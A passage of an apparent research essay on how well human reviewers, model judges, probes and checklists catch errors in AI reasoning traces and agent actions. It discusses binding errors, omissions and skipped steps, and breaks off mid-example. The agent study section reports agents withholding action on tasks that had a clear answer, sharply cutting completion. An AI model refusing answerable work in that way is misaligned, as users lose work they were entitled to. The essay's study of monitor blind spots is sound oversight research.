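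Inspectors also need the right reference to compare the work with. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. The most common error, at 37%, was an omitted dose. The nurses worked from medication cards, and the procedure didn't require them to check the physician's original order, so an error on a card could continue indefinitely. A monitor that reads a trace without the question has the same problem if the trace misstates the question in its opening lines.

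Alexander's own study of 245 reports of airline incidents found no significant difference between slips, lapses and mistakes in who caught them. Air traffic controllers caught more than half of each type, probably because two-thirds of the incidents were deviations from the assigned altitude or course, which a controller can see whatever the cause. The reports leave out errors that pilots corrected before anything happened, and Alexander thinks this is why they contain so few slips. Routine checks revealed 47% of the lapses that the crew caught, more than any other cue. Pilots make these checks at fixed points whether or not anything seems wrong, so they can notice when someone has missed an action.

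### Errors that people defend

After a monitor flags an error, someone has to agree that it is one. Panko distinguishes Eureka errors, which people recognise as soon as someone points them out, from Cassandra errors, which they keep defending. He and Halverson watched teams of students build spreadsheets and found that, for some errors, one member gave a correct warning and the others ignored it. They named these errors after Cassandra, the prophet whom nobody believed. Working in groups greatly reduced the number of Eureka errors but did little to reduce Cassandra errors.

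Arithmetic mistakes are usually Eureka errors, because anyone can redo the calculation. Faulty plans are more likely to be Cassandra errors. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason explains that the ideal plan for reaching a goal is not always obvious, so people may debate whether something was a mistake even after someone detects it. This affects error counts, because if a monitor correctly flags a weak argument that the human reviewer finds convincing, the flag is counted as a false alarm.

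Knowing the outcome can also change a reviewer's judgement. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe experiments in which two groups read the same account of someone's decisions, but with a bad outcome for one group and a neutral outcome for the other. The group given the bad outcome judged the decisions more harshly. Anaesthesiologists also rated identical care as substandard when the patient had come to harm. In related experiments on hindsight, warning people about the bias did not remove it. Reviewers who know that a trace's answer is wrong may therefore find more faults in it than they otherwise would, and they may be too lenient with a trace that reaches the right answer.

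### What carries over to reasoning traces

Allwood's rates are for people checking their own work, who could remember what they meant to do. A monitor has access to that intention only if the trace states it. Traces often do, and about a quarter of the units in the traces that Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues marked up were planning. If a trace says "now subtract Ana's fee" and continues with 96 + 10 = 106, the monitor can detect the conflict between plan and action, much as a person would notice their own slip. Without the stated plan, the monitor has to work out from the problem that the fee should reduce Ana's total.

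The division into slips, lapses and mistakes is harder to apply to AI models. A model cannot press the wrong key. It usually has the whole question in its input while it writes, so leaving out a fee is not forgetting in the human sense, though the model may still fail to use the information. Even with people, the written result may not show which type of error occurred. In Reason's medical examples, either a slip of the pen or ignorance about kidney disease leads a doctor to prescribe too high a dose.

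The human findings that depend on what is visible should transfer better to AI traces than those that depend on memory or attention. A skipped step leaves no line to inspect, whether a person or a model skipped it, and a plausible wrong number attracts less suspicion than an absurd one. Woods's finding about outsiders is less certain to transfer, because a second model may share the first one's assumptions and so lack the fresh view that helped the control-room crews.

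### Predictions for each type of error

There is no reason to expect the exact rates from 16 students to recur with language models. The predictions below are therefore about which errors monitors will catch more often than others. Experiments with human readers and model judges can test these predictions.

- Plain miscalculations should have the highest detection rate. They are the nearest equivalent to Allwood's execution errors and provide a baseline for the other types.
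- Binding errors should be harder to catch than miscalculations, because a sentence that gives Ben's fee to Ana, or Ana's to Ben, reads perfectly well. Proofreaders have the same trouble with typing errors that produce real words. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko puts detection at about 70% for errors such as "love" for "live", compared with 85–95% for non-words such as "ther". Giving the monitor the question should help a great deal. If the monitor has only the trace, and the trace repeats the wrong binding consistently, detection should be close to chance.
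- For dropped terms, the rate should depend on where the term last appeared. If the previous line contains it, monitors should do fairly well, as Anderson's inspectors did with the missing variable. If it appears only in the question or many steps earlier, they should do much worse.
- Skipped steps should have the lowest detection rate of any error that a careful reader could find. A list of the steps that the problem requires should help more than an instruction to check carefully, because routine checks caught many of the pilots' lapses, while Allwood and Montgomery's participants often followed their checking instructions superficially.
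- Unjustified leaps should fall between miscalculations and skipped steps, as solution-method errors did for Allwood's students. They should also cause the most disagreement among reviewers, since many of them will be Cassandra errors.
- Abandoned reflections should be easy to locate, because the trace states the doubt in words, but hard to judge, because many doubts are harmless. Allwood's students found about a quarter of their solution-method errors by first suspecting that something was wrong. If a model's written doubts work in a similar way, the steps just before an unresolved doubt should be wrong more often than other steps.
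- Errors that leave no mark in the text should be undetectable by reading. A monitor with only the text should flag these traces no more often than it flags sound ones, however capable it is.

The spreadsheet studies also suggest that, for every type of error that leaves evidence in the text, monitors will be better at detecting planted errors than errors that models make naturally. The difference should be largest for automated monitors whose developers tuned them on planted errors of the same kind.

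## Can a monitor see that a value has been attached to the wrong thing?

Suppose a trace of the market-stall problem makes a binding error and uses Ben's price of £11 for Ana's boxes as well:

1. Ana takes 12 × 11 = 132.
2. After the fee she keeps 132 − 10 = 122.
3. Ben takes 9 × 11 = 99 and keeps all of it.
4. The difference is 122 − 99 = 23.

The trace puts Ana £23 ahead, when Ben is £13 ahead. All four sums are right and the lines are consistent. A monitor that has only the trace can't detect the error, since two stallholders may well charge the same price, but one that also has the problem can check Ana's price, which is £8.

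Only line 1 conflicts with the problem. Lines 2 and 4 are wrong because they use its result. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls such steps accumulation errors, meaning that they are valid in themselves but rest on a wrong premise. A monitor that checks only whether each line follows from the earlier ones will pass lines 2 to 4, so it can catch the error only at line 1.

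### Do monitors use the problem when they have it?

A monitor can have the question in its input and still make little use of it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models that score solutions to maths problems. Using one of them to pick the best of eight solutions raised a small Llama model's average accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%. When the researchers removed the question from the scoring model's input, accuracy was still 32.2%. When they substituted a question from a different problem, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection.

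The scores changed most when Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, so the scoring models did react to some mismatches. But a random number will usually match nothing in the solution, whereas the £11 in Ana's line does appear in the stall problem. A scoring model that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the question would pass the faulty trace. The researchers did not test values swapped between entities.

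General-purpose models told to look for errors did much better in an older experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 plant nine kinds of error in correct solutions to short maths problems, with 200 examples of each. One kind, the "context value error", gives a named entity an attribute that doesn't match the question, which is close to a binding error. When shown the question, GPT-4 flagged 98.6% of these but only 68.1% of the calculation errors. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison flagged more context value errors than calculation errors.

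Research on human error suggested the opposite order. One likely reason for the difference is that language models in 2024 were poor at arithmetic, so the gap may be smaller with current models. The test also favoured GPT-4, which was judging errors it had planted itself, in problems so short that the right value was always close by. Every trace used to calculate these rates contained an error, so the rates don't measure false alarms.

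The models were worse at classifying the error than at detecting it. Across several versions of the instructions, GPT-3.5 labelled 109 context value errors as calculation errors and only 73 correctly. A developer who used a monitor's labels to count binding errors could therefore greatly undercount them.

### How models keep track of what belongs to what

To check Ana's price, a model judge has to find the right value among several similar ones, which is also what the model writing the trace had to do. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models do this with texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?" They found three mechanisms:

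- The positional mechanism uses the order of the clauses. Ann is in the second clause, so the model retrieves the food in the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. The model looks for the food that goes with "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses an internal pointer to the answer word itself, "pie". It is needed for questions such as "Who loves pie?", because a model reads from left to right and has not yet reached "pie" when it processes "Ann".

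To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers ran a model on two prompts, each with a list and a question. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They then copied the model's activations at the last word of the second prompt into its run on the first. The positional mechanism should now produce jam, which is in the second clause of the first list. The lexical mechanism would produce ale, which Ann loves in that list, and the reflexive mechanism would produce pie. The model's answer shows which mechanism had the most influence.

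In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism worked well for the first few and the last few. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and its signal spread over the neighbouring clauses. The other two mechanisms partly made up for this. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers also increased the distance between clauses by adding filler sentences, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. In the 2-billion-parameter model they tested, this weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated the positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause.

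If the model retrieves from a neighbouring clause by mistake, it will still return the right kind of value, such as another person's drink or another seller's price. That would explain why binding errors tend to look plausible. It also suggests that a model judge could make the same mistake when it looks up a value in a long problem, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not study judges.

Each new step in a long reasoning trace also puts more text between the model and the question. In *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) had models alternate between planning a step and carrying it out, and steered their attention back to the question and the current plan. Accuracy rose for all six models on all six benchmarks, by 0.3 to 15.4 percentage points over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Some of the gain may come from the planning format, but ablation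 tests suggest that the steering contributed a good deal.

### Wrong answers when the right value is in the prompt

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for cases where a model gives the wrong value although the prompt contains the right one and makes clear which to report. In the main task, the prompt sets KEY1 to a word such as "apple", adds filler, sets KEY2 to another word such as "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. There are about 50 candidate words. Most of the models tested had only 2 or 3 billion parameters.

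A model can fail this task in two ways. It may not enter answer mode at all, and produce something like a punctuation mark instead of a candidate word. The researchers call this a gating error. Or it may produce a candidate word but the wrong one, which is a binding error. They separate the two with the scores, or logits, that the model gives to each possible next token:

gate gap = highest score of any candidate − highest score of any other token

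value gap = score of the right candidate − highest score of any wrong candidate

A negative gate gap means a gating error. A positive gate gap with a negative value gap means a binding error.

Karim and colleagues report that binding errors made up 65–100% of the errors in this task, depending on the model and the distance, but their results include one figure below that range, 59.8% for an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. The 100% is for Gemma-2-2B, which made only about four errors in 800 trials.

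The type of filler strongly affected these shares. In the main tests, the filler repeated the competing word 12 times, which draws a model towards that word. When the filler was a single token repeated 512 times, nearly 99% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were gating errors. The high share of binding errors is therefore partly due to the prompt design. Still, real traces often repeat competing values, as the stall trace does with Ben's £11.

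When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong candidate, its activations often still contained the right one. With 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word in 74% of the binding errors, compared with about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens, it did so in 39%. In a harder task, where the prompt gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first, the probe identified the right value in 35% of errors with 256 tokens of filler and 12% with 512.

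Restating the binding closer to the question nearly eliminated the errors in some conditions. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 trials right, but it got 399 right when the researchers repeated the true binding every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler. On the harder task at 2,048 tokens, however, repetition raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%, because the model had stopped entering answer mode.

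The repair also requires someone to know the right binding in advance. The researchers designed controls to test whether a similar-looking but irrelevant or wrong restatement would have the same effect, but report no results for them. A trace that opens by listing each person's price may help its later steps in the same way, and a monitor can compare those steps with the list. If the list has the wrong price for Ana, though, the later steps will match the wrong price.

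### Measuring how much the evidence supports a step

Karim and colleagues also built a check for reasoning traces, based on how much evidence a model needs to overcome a bias. Let p₀ be the probability that the model gives the right value when the relevant evidence is hidden, and p the probability we want it to reach. The least information that the evidence must supply is

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

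The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a bias towards recent words leaves the right value with a probability of 0.05, raising it to 0.9 takes about 2.38 nats. (The paper's worked example gives 2.25 because of an arithmetic error.) Starting from 0.5 would take about 0.37 nats.

To use this on a trace, the researchers have the model cite the passages that support each step. A second model then estimates how likely the step is to be supported, once with the cited passages visible and once with them blacked out. If the passages raise the estimate by less than the required amount, the check flags the step. In the faulty stall trace, line 1 would cite the sentence with Ana's price, which should not raise the estimate for £11.

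The usefulness of a flag depended heavily on how often the model was wrong. On artificial binding tasks with 2,048 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B was right in 99.5% of the traces that passed the check and 63.7% of those it flagged. At 1,024 tokens the model made few errors, but the check still flagged 45% of its traces, and 97% of those had the right answer.

### Comparing the model's answer with a probe

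Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured how often a model's activations contain the right binding when its answer is wrong. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight pairs of an entity and a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. The pairs were new in every trial, so a model couldn't answer from general knowledge. The researchers trained probes on the activations from one third of the trials, used another third to choose which layer to read, and reported results on the rest.

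Picking one of the eight listed tasks at random would be right 12.5% of the time. On the trials that the models got wrong, the probes beat this baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6), so they found the right binding in about a third of the failures. The best result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B.

A probe could have scored above the baseline by favouring the most recent task in the list. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. The probes' answers changed with the entity in the question and were right about half the time on average.

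The average for wrong trials covers only 14 of the 16 models, because the other two made too few errors. One of those two, Qwen2.5-14B, was the largest model in the study and answered 97.9% of the trials correctly. The task therefore provides almost no evidence about the errors that capable models make.

To detect errors, the researchers compared the probe's answer with the model's. Their score is the probe's confidence, positive if the two answers agree and negative if they differ. This score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between the scores of the model's top two answers. The probe's confidence without the sign gave almost no improvement (0.003), since a probe can be confident of the right answer while the model gives a wrong one.

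Predictive entropy, a simpler measure, did nearly as well. It is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers and low when the model concentrates it on one. The probe-based score beat entropy by only 0.025, with a confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078, so there may be no real advantage. Entropy is also easier to use in a monitor for this kind of error, because calculating it requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations or a trained probe.

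When the probe and the model disagreed, Ravulapalli and colleagues then shifted the model's activations away from its own answer and towards the probe's. On a version of the task with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B rose from 32.3% to 75.2%, but Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89.0%, gained less than one point. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

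The repair also turned between 3% and 36% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, because the probe had misread the binding. An operator would have to weigh these new errors against the ones the repair fixes, especially with a model that is usually right.

The models in these recall tests answered with a single word, without first writing a reasoning trace. The probes also did little better than the baseline when a later instruction in the prompt changed an entity's task. This is a serious limitation for reasoning traces, where values change all the time. For example, Ana has £96 before she pays the fee and £86 afterward.

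### The right tool and the wrong record

A binding error matters more when a model can act on it. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email or a customer database to carry out a task. An agent asked to "email Alex about the launch" may correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 simulated office tasks. In four of the six set-ups, the agent had to choose a record and act. These agents never picked the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong record in 24–26% of runs. A monitor that checked only the choice of tool and the format of the command would have missed all of these errors.

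The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. The agents made none when choosing between versions of a document, but they were wrong at least 90% of the time when the right calendar event depended on timing. They did equally badly when nothing identified the right record and they should have asked. The overall error rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

The other two set-ups let the agent hold back if it was unsure which record the user meant. This eliminated the wrong-record errors, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 75% to 32% in one set-up and 26% in the other. Only about one task in twelve was ambiguous, so the agents mostly held back on tasks that had a right answer.

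An agent can also start with the right record and switch to another later. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), the same researchers gave eight models multi-step tasks in which later instructions referred to the record only as "it" or "that account". Of the runs that started with the right record, 18% switched to a wrong one. In tasks with at least three actions, the error rate was about 3% for the first two and 28% for the third.

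Locking the agent to the first record it chooses eliminated drift, but it made a wrong first choice much more damaging. When Babu and Indukuri planted a wrong record at the start of each task, the agents took 907 wrong actions in 1,280 runs without the lock and 2,746 with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the number rose from 52 to 442. Some increase was inevitable because a locked agent cannot recover from a wrong record, but the figures show how often the agents would otherwise have recovered.

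Such an error is hard to see from the later steps. In one task, the user asks the agent to update Northwind Global's account and then email the account's owner, Dana. If the agent starts with the Northwind Labs account instead, it will email Sam, who owns that account. The email is consistent with everything the agent has done, just as line 4 of the faulty stall trace is consistent with line 1. Only the original request shows that both the account and the recipient are wrong.

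The most effective practical remedy was to reread that request. Before each action, a small second model received the user's original description of the record and the list of possible records, but not the agent's history. If it chose a different record, the system replaced the agent's choice. This cut wrong actions by 79%, from 907 to 189. Using the agent's own model for the check cut them to 261, so most of the benefit came from a fresh reading of the request, not from a different model. A monitor could check the stall trace the same way, by looking up Ana's price in the problem before it reads line 1.

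With the check, unnecessary requests for clarification rose from 743 to 2,056, and the share of tasks that the agents completed without a wrong action fell from 29.2% to 25.2%. The check also depends on the original request being clear enough to identify the record. When the second model judged the request ambiguous, the system kept the agent's choice.

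## Why are dropped terms and skipped steps hard to notice?

Suppose a trace of the market-stall problem leaves out Ana's £10 fee:

1. Ana takes 12 × 8 = 96.
2. Ben takes 9 × 11 = 99 and keeps all of it.
3. The difference is 99 − 96 = 3.

The answer should be £13, but every written line is true. Ana did take £96, Ben did take £99, and the difference is £3. When the trace used Ben's price for Ana's boxes, a monitor that could see the question could find the false line by comparing the two. Here the monitor has to notice that the line 96 − 10 = 86 is missing.

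A trace can also mention the fee and then drop it. If this trace opened with "Ana pays a £10 stall fee" and continued with the same three lines, a monitor with only the trace could detect that no later line uses the fee. If the trace never mentions the fee, the monitor has no evidence of an error, since a stallholder may well pay no fee.

Allwood's students noticed none of the steps they had skipped. Newer experiments test whether other readers, both human and AI, also miss skipped steps.

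### Searching for text that isn't there

In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave 14 models an easy version of the task. Each prompt contained a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and the model had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The prompts averaged about 5,000 tokens. A simple program could solve the test by comparing the two versions line by line.

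The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that really were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with reasoning, 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes.

Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. The three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems with inserted sentences from Harry Potter, and between 30% and 74% on poems with deleted lines.

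Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to notice because of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model uses earlier text. As the model processes a token, it compares that token with earlier ones and takes most of its information from those that match best. It can attend to the tokens of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy. To detect the deletion, the model has to attend to the line in the original and establish that nothing in the copy corresponds to it.

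To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a person too. The scores were still well short of perfect with the marker, so the lack of a token to attend to can't be the only problem.

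Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers think this is because a long gap lets a model copy out one continuous passage, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. If the same is true of reasoning traces, a single skipped step would be one of the harder omissions to notice.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current models can compare two documents. A model with access to tools could run a comparison program. But as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect score would not show that a model can notice a missing reasoning step. Their test provides the complete document, whereas someone monitoring a trace has no complete version to compare it with.

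### How often people flag a missing step

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 800 people recruited online. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

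Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers planted an error in the rest. For an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed the claim in one sentence so that it conflicted with another. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset that the situations came from.

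| Reasoning | Flagged overall | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| With a hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

A verdict that contradicted the label made participants more suspicious of all reasoning, including sound reasoning, which probably explains why they flagged more omissions in those cases. The gap between how often they flagged omissions and how often they flagged sound reasoning was smaller when the verdict contradicted the label (21 percentage points) than when it matched (27 points). A wrong answer may therefore prompt people to look for an error without helping them find a missing step.

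Participants also flagged less of the reasoning when it sounded confident (40.5% with phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that") than when it sounded tentative (50.4% with words such as "might" and "perhaps"). This difference was largest for omissions. Participants who missed an error of any type trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7.

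Some of the missed omissions may not have been serious, since participants may have thought a missing sentence was too obvious to state, as Park and colleagues point out. A reader who correctly fills in a gap has little reason to report an error. In the stall problem, however, filling in the missing fee leads to a different answer from the one in the trace.

### Asking a model judge about gaps

The researchers gave the same general question to six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Individual models caught 30–68% of the omissions, 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the hallucinations.

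Repeated checks still missed most omissions. In a separate test with 50 examples of each error, a judge assessed each example five times. It identified the contradictions in every call but the omissions in only 28.4% of calls. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five calls, so flagging a trace whenever any call found an error would still have missed them.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect:

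| Instructions to the judge | Sound reasoning flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Definitions of the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Definitions, plus an instruction to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Adding definitions seems to improve detection with almost no downside, but the 79% figure is probably too high. When Park and colleagues built the test, they used a model judge with the same error definitions to check each planted error, and they replaced any error it did not confirm. This would have removed many of the omissions that such a judge misses. With the more pointed instruction, the judge caught 90% of the omissions but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. An operator would also have to suspect omissions in advance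 to know to add that instruction.

Park and colleagues also used a judge to look for errors in unaltered reasoning. They report that omissions were the most common type, appearing in roughly 56–68% of the chains from the six models. This is hard to reconcile with their follow-up test, in which the judge found errors of any kind in only 19–26% of GPT-5.2's chains. The larger figures may be percentages of errors, not of chains.

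Even the 19–26% may be mostly false alarms. Two human annotators agreed with 92% of the judge's labels in a sample of the unaltered chains, but a judge with the same instructions flagged 20% of the reasoning that people had confirmed was sound. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often models skip steps.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

The evidence that omissions are common is better for medical notes written by AI. Some doctors use AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite three human audits of such notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They then tested whether a model judge could detect omissions when given the consultation transcript.

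The researchers audited 98 existing notes by clinicians and found that every one differed from the transcript in at least one material way, so such notes could not serve as an answer key. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript and used the list to repair the note. They then made a faulty copy by removing, adding or altering one fact. Removing a fact completely was surprisingly difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks, and the others failed mostly because the note still contained the fact somewhere else or no longer read naturally. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

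The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the faulty note a lower score than its sound counterpart, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed at random would score 0.5. Across eight designs, the judges scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered content and only 0.50–0.63 on omissions.

Real monitors have a harder task because they see one note without a sound version to compare it with. On single notes, the design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of those with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones, hardly better than chance. Two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged more than 40% of the omissions but also about 32% of the sound notes.

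Fox and colleagues varied what the judge checked, how it answered, how many times they asked it and how they worded the prompt. They also used a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. Most of these changes raised or lowered detection and false alarms together, much as the instruction to look for missing premises did in the moral reasoning test.

These results partly depend on the model and settings. All eight designs used one GPT-family model with reasoning turned off and a short limit on its answers. A Gemini judge that could reason, given one of the same ordinary prompts, flagged 19.1–20.5% of the notes with omissions and 0.9–3.6% of the sound ones. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content, with paired scores of about 0.95–0.96 against 0.55–0.68 for omissions across two prompts. Near-chance detection on single notes therefore doesn't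 hold for every model, but both model families were worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content.

### Listing what should be there

The human-error research suggested that a list of required steps would help more than an instruction to check carefully. Fox and colleagues had more success with this approach than with any change of wording. Their system works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 on average.
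2. Another pass removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, then grades how serious it would be to leave out each remaining fact.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and marks it fully present, partly present or absent. The system double-checks the facts marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The procedure replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?", which give the model something definite to look for. The system caught 24.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.7% of the sound notes.

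A single prompt telling a model to follow a similar procedure caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound notes. It worked well only with reasoning turned on. It cost about a tenth as much per note as the longer procedure but returned only a score, whereas the longer procedure identifies the missing fact. If one note in ten had an omission, about 40% of the single prompt's flags would be correct, compared with about half of the longer procedure's.

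The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A version of the system that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786 on the same pairs.

Averaging the verdicts can also hide an omission. With 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers the share present by 1/38, or about 2.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from other small differences between notes. In one test, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

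Restricting the rule to critical facts reduces false alarms. When the researchers extended it to less serious facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the sound notes, because a good note leaves out many minor details. A cruder method listed about 62 facts and flagged any note that did not fully cover all of them. It flagged 98.7% of the sound notes.

The test may favour this approach, because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts from the transcripts. They reply that the cruder method, which shares none of the system's prompts, had a similar paired score (0.801), but they also wrote that method, so it isn't a fully independent check. One of the paper's authors, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without being told which had given which verdict, and sided with the system every time.

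Both methods still miss most omissions. The researchers also settled on the flagging rules after seeing some of the results, and the thresholds didn't transfer to real notes from commercial scribes.

People with the right expertise may find omissions no harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues describe a study by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty with omissions is characteristic of model judges. However, Park's 800 participants flagged omissions much less often than contradictions, which counts against that interpretation. Physicians may have a mental list of what a message should contain, which someone judging an unfamiliar moral situation would lack. But the two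 studies used different tasks and materials, so we can't tell whether expertise explains the difference.

### Checking the stall trace against a list

A clinical note records a conversation, so a model can take the list of required facts from the transcript. For a reasoning trace, the problem may not state the required steps, and working them out for a hard problem can be as difficult as solving it. But a skipped step often changes the answer, so a monitor that solves the problem can also compare its answer with the trace's, which isn't possible for a clinical note because it has no final answer.

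Because of these differences, the detection rates for notes are a poor guide to the rates for traces. Two findings from the notes are more likely to apply to traces. Looking for a named item worked better than searching for an unspecified gap, and false alarms rose when the list included things that a sound text can leave out.

For the stall problem, a monitor would read the question before looking at the trace, write down what the answer requires, and then check each item:

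| What the answer requires | What the trace contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's takings from 12 boxes at £8 | Line 1 | Present |
| The £10 fee taken into account for Ana | Nothing | Absent |
| Ben's takings from 9 boxes at £11 | Line 2 | Present |
| The difference between what they keep | Line 3, using Ana's takings instead of what she keeps | Partly present |

The missing fee changes the answer, so the monitor should flag the trace.

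A list for checking a trace should specify what the trace has to do with each fact, because reasoning traces often restate the problem. If the second item were "the trace mentions the fee", a trace that restated the problem and then ignored the fee would pass. The clinical methods had a similar weakness. When the note still stated the removed fact in full elsewhere, the single prompt caught only 4 of 57 omissions and the rule about critical facts caught none.

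But an item that is too specific causes false alarms. A sound trace can calculate what Ana keeps in one line, as 12 × 8 − 10 = 86. Or it can find the £3 difference in takings first and add the fee at the end, for 3 + 10 = 13. That trace never subtracts 10 from 96, so a monitor that requires this step would wrongly flag it.

The monitor can also make the same omission as the trace. If it writes its list before reading the trace, the trace's omissions can't influence the list, but the monitor may still overlook the fee when it reads the question. The fee then won't be on the list, and the faulty trace will pass.

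### Missing factors and wrong signs

When a calculation uses a standard formula, the formula shows which terms the trace should include. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) checks models' medical calculations this way, including estimates of kidney function. Its error categories include missing variables and missing adjustments for the patient's sex, such as a factor of 0.85 for women. Leaving out this factor makes the result about 18% too high, even if all the written arithmetic is correct.

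A model judge compared the formula in each trace with a library covering 55 medical calculators, and the values with annotated patient data. It then checked the arithmetic and the final answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% under the original marking scheme, which checked only the final answer and allowed a 5% margin, and 43.6% with the stepwise checks. The difference also includes wrong formulas, misread values and stricter rounding limits, so we can't use it to count the traces that dropped a term.

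New mathematics usually has no reference formula to check it against. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

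A sign error can be a dropped term, where a minus sign disappears between two lines, or a visible wrong sign. Both can be hard to spot in a long proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the error's spread to three manuscripts was not surprising and that he expected people to find more errors. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs. A reader who checked only the two dependent papers and took the construction as given might have found no error, because the fault was in the construction.

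## When is a jump to a conclusion an error, and can a monitor tell?

Suppose a trace of the market-stall problem reaches the right answer for a bad reason:

1. Ana sells 12 boxes at £8 each and pays a £10 fee.
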